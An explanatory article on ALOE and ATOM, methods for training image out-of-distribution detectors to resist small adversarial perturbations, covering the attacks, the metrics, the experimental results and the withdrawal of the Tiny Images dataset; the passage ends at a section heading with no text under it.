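# ALOE and ATOM, the robust out-of-distribution detection methods of Somesh Jha, Jiefeng Chen and Yixuan Li

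## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how can it be fooled?

An image classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the image shows something that is not on the list. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector screens each input before the classifier's answer is used. It either accepts the input as in-distribution, meaning drawn from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, or rejects it as OOD. ALOE and ATOM are methods of training a detector so that small, deliberate changes to an image are less likely to fool it.

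Both papers are by Jiefeng Chen, Yixuan Li, Yingyu Liang and Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Xi Wu of Google. They posted ALOE to the preprint server arXiv in March 2020 and presented it at a workshop of AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2022. They posted ATOM to arXiv in June 2020 and presented it at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference, in 2021.

Their running example is a camera system that reads traffic signs. The detector runs first and passes the images it accepts to the classifier. A rejection should trigger something safer, such as a request for human help. The detector should reject a picture of a mailbox, since a mailbox is not a traffic sign. In an outlier attack, an attacker changes the mailbox picture slightly so that the detector accepts it, and the classifier, which has no class for mailboxes, reads it as a stop sign (or as "speed limit 70"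 in the ATOM version). In an inlier attack, the attacker slightly changes a picture of a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it, and the car does not act on the sign.

In both cases the target is the detector. The better-known kind of adversarial example targets the classifier, making it mistake one known class for another, such as a stop sign for a yield sign. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) explicitly distinguish the two in *ATOM*. The difference matters in practice because hardening the classifier does not stop attacks that start from OOD images. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, attacked classifiers that already had defences against ordinary adversarial examples. Attacks that started from OOD images produced the attacker's chosen class up to four times as often as attacks that started from in-distribution images.

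"Out-of-distribution" covers two situations. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a new class, like the mailbox. In covariate shift, the class is known but looks different, like a stop sign half covered in snow or seen through a lower-quality camera. ALOE and ATOM deal with semantic shift, where the detector should reject the input. It is much less clear whether it should reject the snowy stop sign, which still means stop and which the classifier may still read correctly. It can also be unclear whether a class is new. The pickup truck class in the CIFAR-100 dataset counts as new relative to CIFAR-10, a related standard set of small photographs in ten classes, even though CIFAR-10 includes automobiles and trucks.

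### From class probabilities to a detection score

Most of these detectors reuse what the classifier already computes. The network's last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With three classes, logits of 4, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2%, while logits that are closer together, such as 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, become 40%, 33% and 27%.

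**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** uses the largest of these probabilities as the detection score and accepts the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), where they also warned that softmax probabilities are poor measures of confidence. Their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The score was still useful because real digits tended to score higher.

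**ODIN**, which Li co-wrote before the work on ALOE, adds two adjustments. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first divide every logit by a large "temperature", typically 1,000. This shrinks the top probabilities in the example above to 33.41% and 33.34%, but a detector needs only their ordering, and the score now reflects how far the top logit is above all the others. They then change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, which tends to raise it more for in-distribution images than for OOD ones.

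**The Mahalanobis detector** uses the network's internal features instead of its final probabilities. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) compute the average feature vector of each class and score an input by its distance to the nearest average, correcting for how widely the features spread in each direction. They do this at several layers and combine the scores using weights from a logistic regression.

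**Outlier exposure (OE)** changes how the network is trained. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) add a second term to the usual classification loss. This term uses auxiliary outliers, unlabelled images that stand in for everything unfamiliar, and penalizes the network for any departure from equal class probabilities on them. For CIFAR-10, they drew the outliers from a collection of 80 million small web images, after removing those that also appear in the CIFAR datasets, and tested on other OOD datasets.

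ODIN's method suggests how an attack might work. If one small step along the gradient can raise the score of any image, an attacker can take several such steps on an out-of-distribution image, such as a picture of a mailbox.

### Budgets, attacks and adversarial training

An attacker who may change an image without limit can paste in a stop sign, so researchers set a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the most any pixel value may change on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary images store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255, the default in the ALOE experiments, lets a value of 128 become 127 or 129. ATOM uses 8/255, about 3% of the range, which lets the same value become anything from 120 to 136. The budget applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 colour image at once.

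Changes this small are hard to see. In a 2020 paper, *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein gave a picture of a chimpanzee to a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure. None of the classifier's ten classes is a chimpanzee, and its confidence in "dog" was 15%, close to the 10% each class would get if it were completely uncertain. They raised that confidence to 100% by changing each pixel value by at most 0.01, which is between two and three steps on the 255 scale.

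The standard way to find such a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L) )

L is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels. Each step moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that increases L, and the projection Π brings any value that has left the budget back within it. The step then repeats. In ATOM's tests, Chen and colleagues allow 40 steps of 1/255 within a budget of 8/255. A value can move from its starting point to the edge of the budget in eight steps, so most of the steps refine the combination of pixel changes.

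The choice of L makes this an attack on a detector. For detectors that use softmax scores, Chen and colleagues set L to the negative log probability averaged over all classes. L is smallest when every class is equally likely, and it grows as the probabilities of some classes approach zero. Increasing L on a mailbox therefore pushes the output away from uniform and towards a confident answer, which can be any class. An inlier attack instead decreases L to flatten the output on a real stop sign.

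PGD requires access to the network's weights, which researchers call the white-box setting. When PGD fails to find a harmful perturbation, one may still exist. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and kept arriving at similar loss values, which is decent evidence that more harmful perturbations are hard to find by following gradients. PGD may be less reliable around OOD images. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that the network's output there can be completely flat across the whole perturbation budget, so the gradient is zero, the attack stalls, and a fragile detector looks robust. To guard against this, they used 500 steps, five restarts and perturbations carried over from other models.

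Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Ordinary training looks for network weights that minimise the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the average of the *worst* loss within the budget:

minimise over weights θ: average of [ max over allowed perturbations δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where y is the correct label. In each round PGD approximates the inner maximum for the current weights, and an ordinary training step then reduces the loss on the perturbed images. It helps, though only up to a point. Their best CIFAR-10 classifier kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks in their tests. ALOE and ATOM apply the same idea to the detector.

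### Measuring a detector: FPR95 and AUROC

In this invented example, a detector has scored 20 in-distribution images and five OOD images. A higher score means the image is more like the training data.

| | In-distribution scores | OOD scores | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.40, 0.70, and eighteen between 0.90 and 0.98 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.80 | 20% | 95% |
| Outlier attack | the same | 0.85, and four at 0.99 | 100% | 18% |

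FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. Here 95% is 19 of the 20 in-distribution images, so the threshold sits just below 0.70 and the detector rejects the image that scored 0.40. Of the five OOD images, only the one that scored 0.80 passes, so FPR95 is 20%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input, so it needs no threshold. Pairing each of the 20 in-distribution images with each of the 5 OOD images gives 100 pairs. The eighteen high-scoring in-distribution images score higher in all 90 of their pairs, the image at 0.70 in four of its five, and the image at 0.40 in one of its five, so the AUROC is 95%. A detector whose scores carry no information would have an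 AUROC of 50%.

After the outlier attack, all five OOD images score above the threshold. The only pairs still ranked correctly are the eighteen between the high-scoring in-distribution images and the OOD image at 0.85, so AUROC drops to 18%. This is far below chance because the attack pushes OOD scores above the in-distribution ones, which reverses the order rather than making it random. Flipping the detector's decisions would not repair it, because images that nobody has attacked keep their usual order. Real detectors can fail in the same way. Chen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.34% for outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 under attack.

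In both papers "positive" means in-distribution, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts, such as the mailbox that passes for a sign. In everyday speech, a false positive is a false alarm. The ALOE paper reports "FPR at 95% TPR" (true positive rate) and the ATOM paper "FPR at 5% FNR" (false negative rate). These are the same measure, because a detector that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs rejects the other 5%. The FPR95 in the original outlier exposure paper is not comparable with these numbers, because Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives. Their figure is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under either convention.

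When a detector is under attack, Chen and colleagues count an OOD input as a false positive if *any* perturbation within the budget gets it accepted. They can only measure the share of OOD inputs for which their attack found such a perturbation, so the reported false positive rate is a lower bound on the true rate.

### Earlier attempts at a robust detector

Both the attack and interest in defending against it predate ALOE. In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues showed that detectors that caught close to 85% of unmodified OOD inputs could miss up to 99.8% of perturbed ones. Four earlier or roughly simultaneous defences recur in the comparisons.

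- **ACET**, from Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, applies adversarial training to noise images, so that the network's confidence stays low even at the worst point near each of them.
- **CCU**, from Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combines the classifier with simple density models of in-distribution and outlier data, and its class probabilities provably approach uniform far from the training images.
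- **ROWL**, from Sehwag's group, adds a background class for OOD images and trains adversarially on in-distribution and OOD images alike.
- **GOOD**, the certified method of Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, passes whole intervals of pixel values through the network to compute a ceiling on its confidence anywhere within the budget, and trains to lower that ceiling.

Chen and colleagues object that ACET and CCU were tested for resistance to attack only on random noise, which is very different from a picture of a mailbox. The chimpanzee picture gives a small hint of how much this matters. The perturbation that Bitterwolf and colleagues had built against outlier exposure also raised CCU's confidence in "dog" to 99%, while ACET stayed at 13%. GOOD gave 15% on the perturbed picture, with a guarantee that no perturbation within the 0.01 budget could raise its confidence in any class to 22.7%.

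## How does ALOE train a detector against attacks from both sides?

ACET, CCU and GOOD all guard against an OOD image that an attacker wants accepted. ALOE, short for Adversarial Learning with inlier and Outlier Exposure, also guards against the reverse case, a real stop sign that an attacker wants rejected. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, score a detector on both kinds of mistake at once. They call the score the detection error, here under attack:

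error = ½ · ( E<sub>x∼P</sub> max<sub>δ</sub> 1[G(x+δ) = reject] + E<sub>x∼Q</sub> max<sub>δ</sub> 1[G(x+δ) = accept] )

P is the distribution of in-distribution inputs, Q a distribution of OOD inputs, G the detector and δ any perturbation within the budget. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Because of the max, an image counts as a mistake if even one allowed perturbation fools the detector. If an attacker can get 10% of stop signs rejected and 30% of mailboxes accepted, the error is 20%. A detector that accepts every input or rejects every input has an error of 50%.

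### The attack

Chen and colleagues search for harmful perturbations with PGD. The search starts from a random perturbation within the budget and takes ten steps of 1/255. Each step lowers a loss that depends on which kind of image is under attack.

- For an in-distribution image, the loss is the same average negative log probability as in ATOM's tests, and lowering it flattens the output.
- For an OOD image, the loss is the entropy of the output, −Σ F<sub>i</sub> log F<sub>i</sub>, where F<sub>i</sub> is the probability of class i. With ten classes this is 2.3 for a uniform output and 0 when one class has all the probability. Lowering it makes the network confident in some class, no matter which.

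An attack budget of 1/255 is enough to break every standard detector on CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure with ODIN's score performed best without an attack, but under attack its FPR95 rose from 4.17% to 99.02%. Outlier exposure with the plain softmax score went from 4.47% to 99.99%, and its detection error reached 50.00% even at the most favourable threshold, no better than accepting every input.

The attack does this much damage partly because it lowers the scores of in-distribution images while raising those of OOD images, so a threshold that still accepts 95% of the attacked in-distribution images has to be very low. A deployed detector would use a threshold set beforehand on ordinary images. Under the same attack, it would accept fewer OOD images than these figures suggest, but it would also reject more than 5% of the real stop signs.

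### The training objective

ALOE trains the network on worst-case versions of both kinds of image:

minimise over weights θ: Σ<sub>(x,y)</sub> max<sub>δ</sub> [ −log F<sub>θ</sub>(x+δ)<sub>y</sub> ] + λ · Σ<sub>x</sub> max<sub>δ</sub> [ CE(F<sub>θ</sub>(x+δ), uniform) ]

The first sum is ordinary adversarial training on labelled training images. Its perturbations lower the probability of the correct class y, whereas the test attack flattens the output regardless of the label. The training should still help against that attack, because the detection score is the largest class probability. If the correct class keeps a probability of at least 80% everywhere within the budget, the score cannot fall below 80% either. Training also uses fewer PGD steps than the tests, two rather than ten at a budget of 1/255.

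The second sum runs over auxiliary outliers. Its cross-entropy term, CE, is the same penalty that outlier exposure uses, except that ALOE first perturbs each outlier to make the network as confident as possible. The weight λ is 0.5, and each training batch holds 64 labelled images and 128 outliers.

Removing parts of ALOE gives two simpler methods. ADV keeps only the first sum, so it trains without outliers. AOE keeps both sums but does not perturb the outliers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2020) released code in which these variants are options in a single training script, so comparing them with ALOE is a fair test of what each part contributes.

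Chen and colleagues offer a bound to explain why training on random web images should help a detector reject textures or house numbers. A detector's robust error on the test data is at most the sum of the error of the best available detector on that data, the detector's own error on the training data, and half of a "divergence" between the auxiliary outliers and the test OOD data. The divergence is small if detectors that do better on one also do better on the other. In their illustration, the in-distribution data fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, the auxiliary outliers fill a disc to the north, and the test outliers fill a disc to the east. The detector can only be a circle around the origin, so shrinking it to exclude the northern disc also excludes the eastern one. A neural network's boundary has no such symmetry. The bound also weakens as the divergence grows, and the divergence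 is hard to know before the test data arrive.

### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues trained a 100-layer DenseNet, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). They took the auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators have since withdrawn. They tested the CIFAR models on six OOD datasets: house numbers (SVHN), textures, and four sets of scene photographs. For GTSRB, they replaced the house numbers with CIFAR-10 images. The results below are for CIFAR-10, averaged over the six test sets, with an attack budget of 1/255.

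| Training | In-distribution images | Auxiliary outliers | FPR95, no attack | FPR95, attack | AUROC, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | clean | clean | 4.47% | 99.99% | 25.13% |
| ADV | perturbed | none | 66.99% | 98.44% | 66.73% |
| AOE | perturbed | clean | 10.46% | 88.91% | 78.39% |
| ALOE | perturbed | perturbed | 5.47% | 53.99% | 91.26% |
| OE+ODIN | clean | clean | 4.17% | 99.02% | 34.29% |
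| ALOE+ODIN | perturbed | perturbed | 4.48% | 41.59% | 92.69% |

The abstract reports an AUROC improvement of 58.4 points on CIFAR-10, which is the difference between the last two rows. On CIFAR-100 the improvement is 46.59 points, from 20.02% to 66.61%. Both figures compare ALOE with a detector that had no defence. AOE, which also uses adversarial training, is a stronger baseline. ALOE's gain over it on CIFAR-10 is about 14 points, or 13 if ALOE, like AOE, is run without ODIN.

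I would not conclude from this that perturbing the outliers is a minor refinement.

FPR95 falls by only 11 points from OE to AOE, then by another 35 from AOE to ALOE. It is measured at a single threshold, which is closer to how a detector would operate.

Even without an attack, ADV has an FPR95 of 66.99%, which is worse than the 51.67% of an ordinary classifier with the MSP score. Training a network to resist attacks on in-distribution images alone can therefore make it worse at detecting out-of-distribution ones.

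The defended detector is still weak on natural photographs. Under attack, ALOE+ODIN accepts 41.59% of OOD images on CIFAR-10 and 88.50% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, it accepts 99% of house-number images. With an attack budget of 4/255, it accepts 78.46% of OOD images on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues did not test larger budgets, but others later tested ALOE at 8/255.

Detection is much easier on the traffic signs of GTSRB, where OE+ODIN accepts only 14.14% of OOD images under attack at 1/255 and ALOE+ODIN accepts 0.69%. The gap is much wider at 4/255, where OE+ODIN accepts 99.45% and ALOE+ODIN 13.85%. Signs look very little like the scenes and textures in the test sets, which probably explains much of the difference from CIFAR.

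Chen and colleagues ran every experiment once. On CIFAR-10, AOE's AUROC under attack is higher at 4/255 (59.16%) than at 3/255 (54.43%), although the larger budget gives the attacker more freedom. They trained a separate model for each budget, so the reversal may reflect variation between training runs. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little, but the 35-point gap between AOE and ALOE is too large to dismiss as such variation.

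At a budget of 1/255, ALOE lowers accuracy on clean images slightly on GTSRB (from 99.33% with standard training to 98.91%) and CIFAR-10 (from 94.08% to 93.89%), and more on CIFAR-100 (from 75.26% to 71.62%). The loss grows with the budget. At 4/255, accuracy on GTSRB is 95.14%, so the classifier gets about one clean sign in 20 wrong, compared with one in 150 under standard training. When the attacker targets the classifier at that budget, ALOE's model classifies 61% of signs correctly, against 88% for ADV. A robust detector can therefore accept a real sign that the classifier then misclassifies.

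### Does the attack account for ODIN?

The best results in the table rely on ODIN, which applies temperature scaling and slightly changes each pixel. The attack's pseudocode includes neither step and uses the plain softmax output. Chen and colleagues therefore call the attack "white-box" for MSP and outlier exposure but only an indirect, "gray-box" attack on ODIN.

The omission could matter at such small budgets. ODIN's nudge is 0.0014 per pixel value on CIFAR-10 and 0.0028 on CIFAR-100, about 36% and 71% of the attacker's budget of 1/255. The nudge comes after the attack and may undo some of it. An attacker who planned for it might do better, so ALOE+ODIN's 12-point advantage in FPR95 over plain ALOE is uncertain. Plain ALOE's 53.99% is more reliable, though it too comes from a ten-step attack. ALOE's advantage over outlier exposure does not depend on ODIN. When both use the plain softmax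 score, the AUROC gain is 66 points, larger than the advertised 58.4.

### Was the two-sided problem new?

Chen and colleagues present robust OOD detection, with attacks on both in-distribution and OOD inputs, as a novel problem, though parts of it had already been studied. They cite 2019 work by Phillip Pope, Yogesh Balaji and Soheil Feizi, who attacked flow-based generative models, which estimate how likely an image is. One attack lowered the likelihood of in-distribution images, and another raised the likelihood of OOD images.

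ROWL, which Sehwag and colleagues proposed in May 2019, came close to ALOE's training because it perturbs both in-distribution and OOD images. The wrong answers an attacker could induce for a stop sign include ROWL's background class, so this training already resists false rejections. But when Sehwag's group attacked OOD detectors, they started only from OOD images.

The method most similar to ALOE appeared in the same month. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) proposed RATIO in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, with an objective that has the same two terms as ALOE's. RATIO differs mainly in how it measures a perturbation. It limits the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes), with separate limits for in-distribution and OOD images. A change of 1/255 in all 3,072 values of a small colour image has a length of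 0.22, while RATIO's tests on OOD images allow a length of 1.0.

On CIFAR-10, RATIO reached a worst-case AUROC of 84.3%, against 8.7% for outlier exposure and 42.0% for adversarial training on in-distribution images alone. Augustin and colleagues used four attacks, three of them with 100 iterations and five restarts, which is a more demanding search than ALOE's ten steps. RATIO's results are not directly comparable with ALOE's, but they are independent evidence for adversarial training on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. ALOE is still distinctive in directly attacking a classifier-based detector's acceptance of in-distribution inputs and counting the resulting rejections in its error measure.

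### Should a detector accept a perturbed stop sign?

ALOE treats a slightly perturbed stop sign as in-distribution, so its error measure counts rejecting it as a mistake. Lee's group had instead designed the Mahalanobis detector to detect adversarial examples as well as OOD inputs.

To support their position, Chen and colleagues perturbed CIFAR images to fool the classifier and measured how often detectors rejected them. At thresholds that reject 5% of unperturbed in-distribution images, the detectors rejected 4% to 13% of the perturbed images on CIFAR-10 and 0.06% to 8% on CIFAR-100. They concluded that the perturbed images are closer to in-distribution images than to OOD ones.

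This is weak evidence about what a detector *should* do. An attack that fools a classifier often makes it assign high confidence to the wrong class, and a detector that relies on confidence will then accept the image. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labels only 25% of attacked images correctly, and MSP rejects 11% of them, so at least 64% are both accepted and misclassified. The argument for accepting an attacked image is stronger when the classifier still labels it correctly. ALOE's classifier does so for 84% of attacked images on CIFAR-10, but only 56% on CIFAR-100.

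Four of ALOE's five authors later took up this problem with new collaborators in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023), which makes the penalty for a rejection depend on the size r of the perturbation. Under its "ramp" loss, the penalty is (1 − r/ε)<sup>t</sup>, where ε is the perturbation budget. With t = 1 and a budget of 8/255, the penalty is 1 for rejecting an unperturbed sign, 0.75 for one perturbed by 2/255, and 0 for one perturbed by the full 8/255. The "step" loss applies the full penalty up to a chosen perturbation size and none beyond it. The penalty for a misclassification is always 1. ALOE's measure, by contrast, applies the full penalty to every rejection within the budget and none for accepting a sign that the classifier misclassifies.

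If a robustness measure does not penalise rejecting perturbed images, a method can score well while rejecting images it should classify. CCAT, an earlier method that rejects inputs on which the classifier is unsure, did well on handwritten digits under such a measure. It rejected under 2% of clean digits and had a robust accuracy of 75.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.4. Yet Chen and colleagues found that, for 99.3% of the digits, it would reject some perturbation no larger than 0.02. An attacker could therefore shut such a system down with changes too small to justify rejection.

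Their theory suggests a compromise in which a two-class classifier rejects only inputs close to the decision boundary. Suppose it rejects inputs whose distance from the boundary is at most a quarter of the perturbation budget, and a rejection counts as an error only if the perturbation is also no larger than a quarter of the budget. Its error against the full budget is then no higher than the original classifier's error against three quarters of the budget. If every rejection counts as an error, the guarantee is worse than having no reject option, because the bound is then the original classifier's error against one and a quarter times the budget.

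CPR, the training and rejection method that grew out of this analysis, reduced the combined loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, including under attacks not used in training. But the loss applies only to images with a correct class, so it can't be used to decide whether rejecting a stop sign is worse than accepting a mailbox. ALOE's measure counts the two errors as equally bad.

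## How does ATOM choose its training examples, and what does that add?

ALOE picks its auxiliary outliers at random, as outlier exposure does, and most of these images soon become too easy to improve the detector. Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 detector on random outliers and, every ten epochs (passes through the training images), used it to score 400,000 auxiliary images by the probability it assigned to "OOD". By epoch 30, most scores were close to 1. An image that scores 0.999 adds only 0.001 to the training loss, compared with 0.69 for one that scores 0.5, so it barely changes the network.

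ATOM (Adversarial Training with informative Outlier Mining) selects new outliers in every epoch based on the network's current scores, instead of choosing them at random.

### One epoch on CIFAR-10

1. Draw 400,000 random images from the auxiliary set.
2. Score them with the current network and sort them from hardest (lowest OOD score) to easiest.
3. Skip the hardest eighth, which is 50,000 images.
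4. Train on the next 100,000, together with the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. The easiest 250,000 go unused.

The parameter q is the share of images that ATOM skips, starting with the hardest, and here it is 0.125. On CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues set q to 0.5, so ATOM skips the hardest 200,000 images and trains on the next 100,000.

ATOM skips the hardest images because some of them are not outliers. Both CIFAR datasets are labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, the default auxiliary set, and removing the CIFAR images leaves near-duplicates behind. A photograph of a car that is not in CIFAR-10 still gets a low OOD score because it shows a car, and training the network to call it OOD would damage the detector. When the auxiliary set contains little in-distribution material, as was the case for a classifier of house numbers (SVHN), skipping none (q = 0) works best.

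The network has one output more than there are classes, so a CIFAR-10 network has eleven, and the last one means "OOD". With K known classes, the training objective is

minimise over weights θ: average over (x,y) of [ −log F<sub>θ</sub>(x)<sub>y</sub> ] + λ · average over outliers x of max<sub>δ</sub> [ −log F<sub>θ</sub>(x+δ)<sub>K+1</sub> ]

with λ = 1. The first term is ordinary classification. The second raises the OOD probability of each outlier at its worst perturbation, which ATOM approximates with five PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. ATOM perturbs half of the outliers in each batch and leaves the other half clean, so that the detector also works on unmodified images. At test time the detector rejects an input if its OOD probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise the classifier picks the most probable of the K known classes.

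ATOM perturbs only outliers, whereas ALOE also perturbs the labelled images. This preserves ATOM's classification accuracy, which is 95.20% on CIFAR-10 and 75.06% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.39% and 75.05% for standard training. However, training is slow, taking about 21 hours on one GPU, compared with 5 for outlier exposure and 17 for ACET.

### Four tests

Chen and colleagues tested each detector on four versions of the OOD images.

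- **Natural:** the images are unmodified.
- **Corruption:** the attacker makes 75 versions of each image, using 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effect and digital distortion at five severities, and submits the one with the lowest OOD score. This requires only the detector's outputs.
- **L∞ (L-infinity):** the attacker runs PGD with the usual limit on each pixel value, known as an L∞ budget, here 8/255.
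- **Combined:** the attacker corrupts the image first and then runs PGD on the result.

The table gives FPR95 on CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Training | Natural | Corruption | L∞ | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 3.66% | 56.25% | 99.94% | 99.99% |
| ACET | 12.28% | 66.93% | 74.45% | 96.88% |
| ATOM without mining | 2.65% | 42.28% | 44.31% | 65.17% |
| NTOM (mining, no adversarial training) | 1.87% | 30.58% | 99.90% | 99.99% |
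| ATOM | 1.69% | 25.26% | 20.55% | 38.89% |

The paper's headline margins come from this comparison. ATOM beats ACET by 53.9 percentage points under the L∞ attack and by 57.99 points under the combined attack. Under corruption, it beats OE by 30.99 points. Chen and colleagues retrained ACET on Tiny Images instead of noise, so it had the same auxiliary data as ATOM.

### Does the gain come from mining?

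The two middle rows each use only one of ATOM's two components, outlier mining and adversarial training. NTOM, which mines outliers but never perturbs them, fails against the L∞ attack as completely as OE does. Resistance to that attack therefore depends on adversarial training. Adding mining to adversarial training lowers FPR95 from 44.31% to 20.55% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.33% to 38.72% on CIFAR-100. Against corruptions on CIFAR-10, mining alone helps more than adversarial training alone, with an FPR95 of 30.58% for NTOM and 42.28% for adversarial training on random outliers.

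Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit of mining to images near the detector's boundary, and their test of different q values supports this for natural images. When q is 0.75, ATOM trains on the easiest quarter of the 400,000 images, and FPR95 on natural CIFAR-10 tests rises from 1.69% to 5.35%.

Under the L∞ attack, the same detector has an FPR95 of 21.87%, close to ATOM's 20.55% and about half the 44.31% for random outliers. Its AUROC of 93.37% is higher than ATOM's 88.94%. If hard examples produced the whole improvement, training on the easiest images should have worked less well than training on random ones. Mining ranks images before ATOM perturbs them, so an easy image may become hard once perturbed, which could explain the result. It could also be chance, since Chen and colleagues trained each model once. The CIFAR-100 results fit their account better. There, the easiest quarter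 gives an FPR95 of 62.66% under the L∞ attack, much closer to the 70.33% for random outliers than to ATOM's 38.72%.

### Where ATOM still fails

The combined attack gets 93.44% of OOD images accepted on CIFAR-100. Corruption alone gets 93.15% accepted, so adding PGD makes little difference. The house-number classifier resists each attack separately, with 5.47% of OOD images accepted under corruption and 7.02% under the L∞ attack, but 96.33% are accepted when the two are combined.

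The 20.55% average under the L∞ attack on CIFAR-10 also combines very different results. ATOM accepts 0.38% of attacked images from LSUN-crop and 52.76% from LSUN-resize. Both datasets come from the same collection of scene photographs, but LSUN-crop consists of small patches cut from the photographs, while LSUN-resize consists of whole photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Without an attack, ATOM accepts 0.25% of LSUN-crop and 0.41% of LSUN-resize, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference. Validation under attack on held-out Tiny Images would not have revealed it either, because the same detector accepted only 5.42% of them.

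A stronger attack, with 100 steps and five random restarts, finds successful perturbations that the default attack missed. It raises ATOM's FPR95 from 20.55% to 26.88% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.72% to 45.11% on CIFAR-100. These rates are still much lower than ACET's, which rise to 76.66% and 87.13%.

Chen and colleagues describe ATOM as generalising to "unseen" attacks because it never trains on corrupted images, but corrupted images did influence their choice of q. They tried five values on 10,000 held-out Tiny Images and kept the one with the lowest FPR95 averaged over all four tests, two of which involve corruption. This made no difference for CIFAR-10, where q = 0.125 also does best on the natural and L∞ tests alone. For CIFAR-100, they would have chosen q = 0.25 instead of 0.5 if they had used only those two tests. The effect is modest, as FPR95 under corruption on the CIFAR-100 test data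 is 97.71% with q = 0.25 and 93.15% with q = 0.5.

### How much depends on the auxiliary images?

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiments with ImageNet-RC, a set of 1.28 million photographs, used without their labels, that were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and randomly cropped to 32 by 32. Some of its classes overlap with CIFAR's, but the crops rarely show the objects. Setting q = 0 worked best throughout. In a separate experiment they kept Tiny Images and replaced the DenseNet with another standard network, WideResNet. The table shows the difference in FPR95, in percentage points, between ATOM and the best competing method on CIFAR-10 in each case.

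| Auxiliary set and network | Corruption | L∞ | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Images, DenseNet | 30.99 | 53.90 | 57.99 |
| ImageNet-RC, DenseNet | 6.13 | 9.64 | 36.86 |
| Tiny Images, WideResNet | 22.61 | 6.56 | 16.01 |

ATOM performs best in every comparison, but the large margins in the headline results come from one particular combination of settings. With ImageNet-RC, ACET's FPR95 under the L∞ attack falls from 74.45% to 17.10%, while ATOM's falls to 7.46%. Changing the auxiliary set therefore reduced ACET's FPR95 more than replacing ACET with ATOM did. On CIFAR-100, ATOM's L∞ margin over ACET shrinks to 8 points with ImageNet-RC but is 51 points with WideResNet.

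The better auxiliary set also fixes some of ATOM's failures. Under the combined attack, FPR95 drops from 96.33% to 7.30% for the house-number classifier and from 93.44% to 58.49% for CIFAR-100. Detection on natural images gets slightly worse for CIFAR-10, where FPR95 rises from 1.69% to 4.08%.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports similar sensitivity in ordinary outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 model's detection of most new-class test sets but not of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that look little like photographs. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. ATOM's accuracy figures above come from ordinary CIFAR test images, so they don't rule out a similar drop.

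Around 1 July 2020, shortly after the first version of ATOM appeared, the makers of its auxiliary set, 80 Million Tiny Images, withdrew the dataset. Antonio Torralba and Bill Freeman of MIT and Rob Fergus of New York University had collected the pictures automatically, using nouns from the word database WordNet. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they apologised for derogatory category names and offensive images, and explained that the dataset was too large, and its pictures too small, to check reliably by hand. They asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete existing copies. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported that nearly 2,000 images carried a racial slur as their label.

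The version of ATOM published in 2021 still uses Tiny Images by default. Anyone who follows the request to stop using that dataset cannot rerun the main experiments, so the ImageNet-RC results are more useful for comparison.

### What the theory proves

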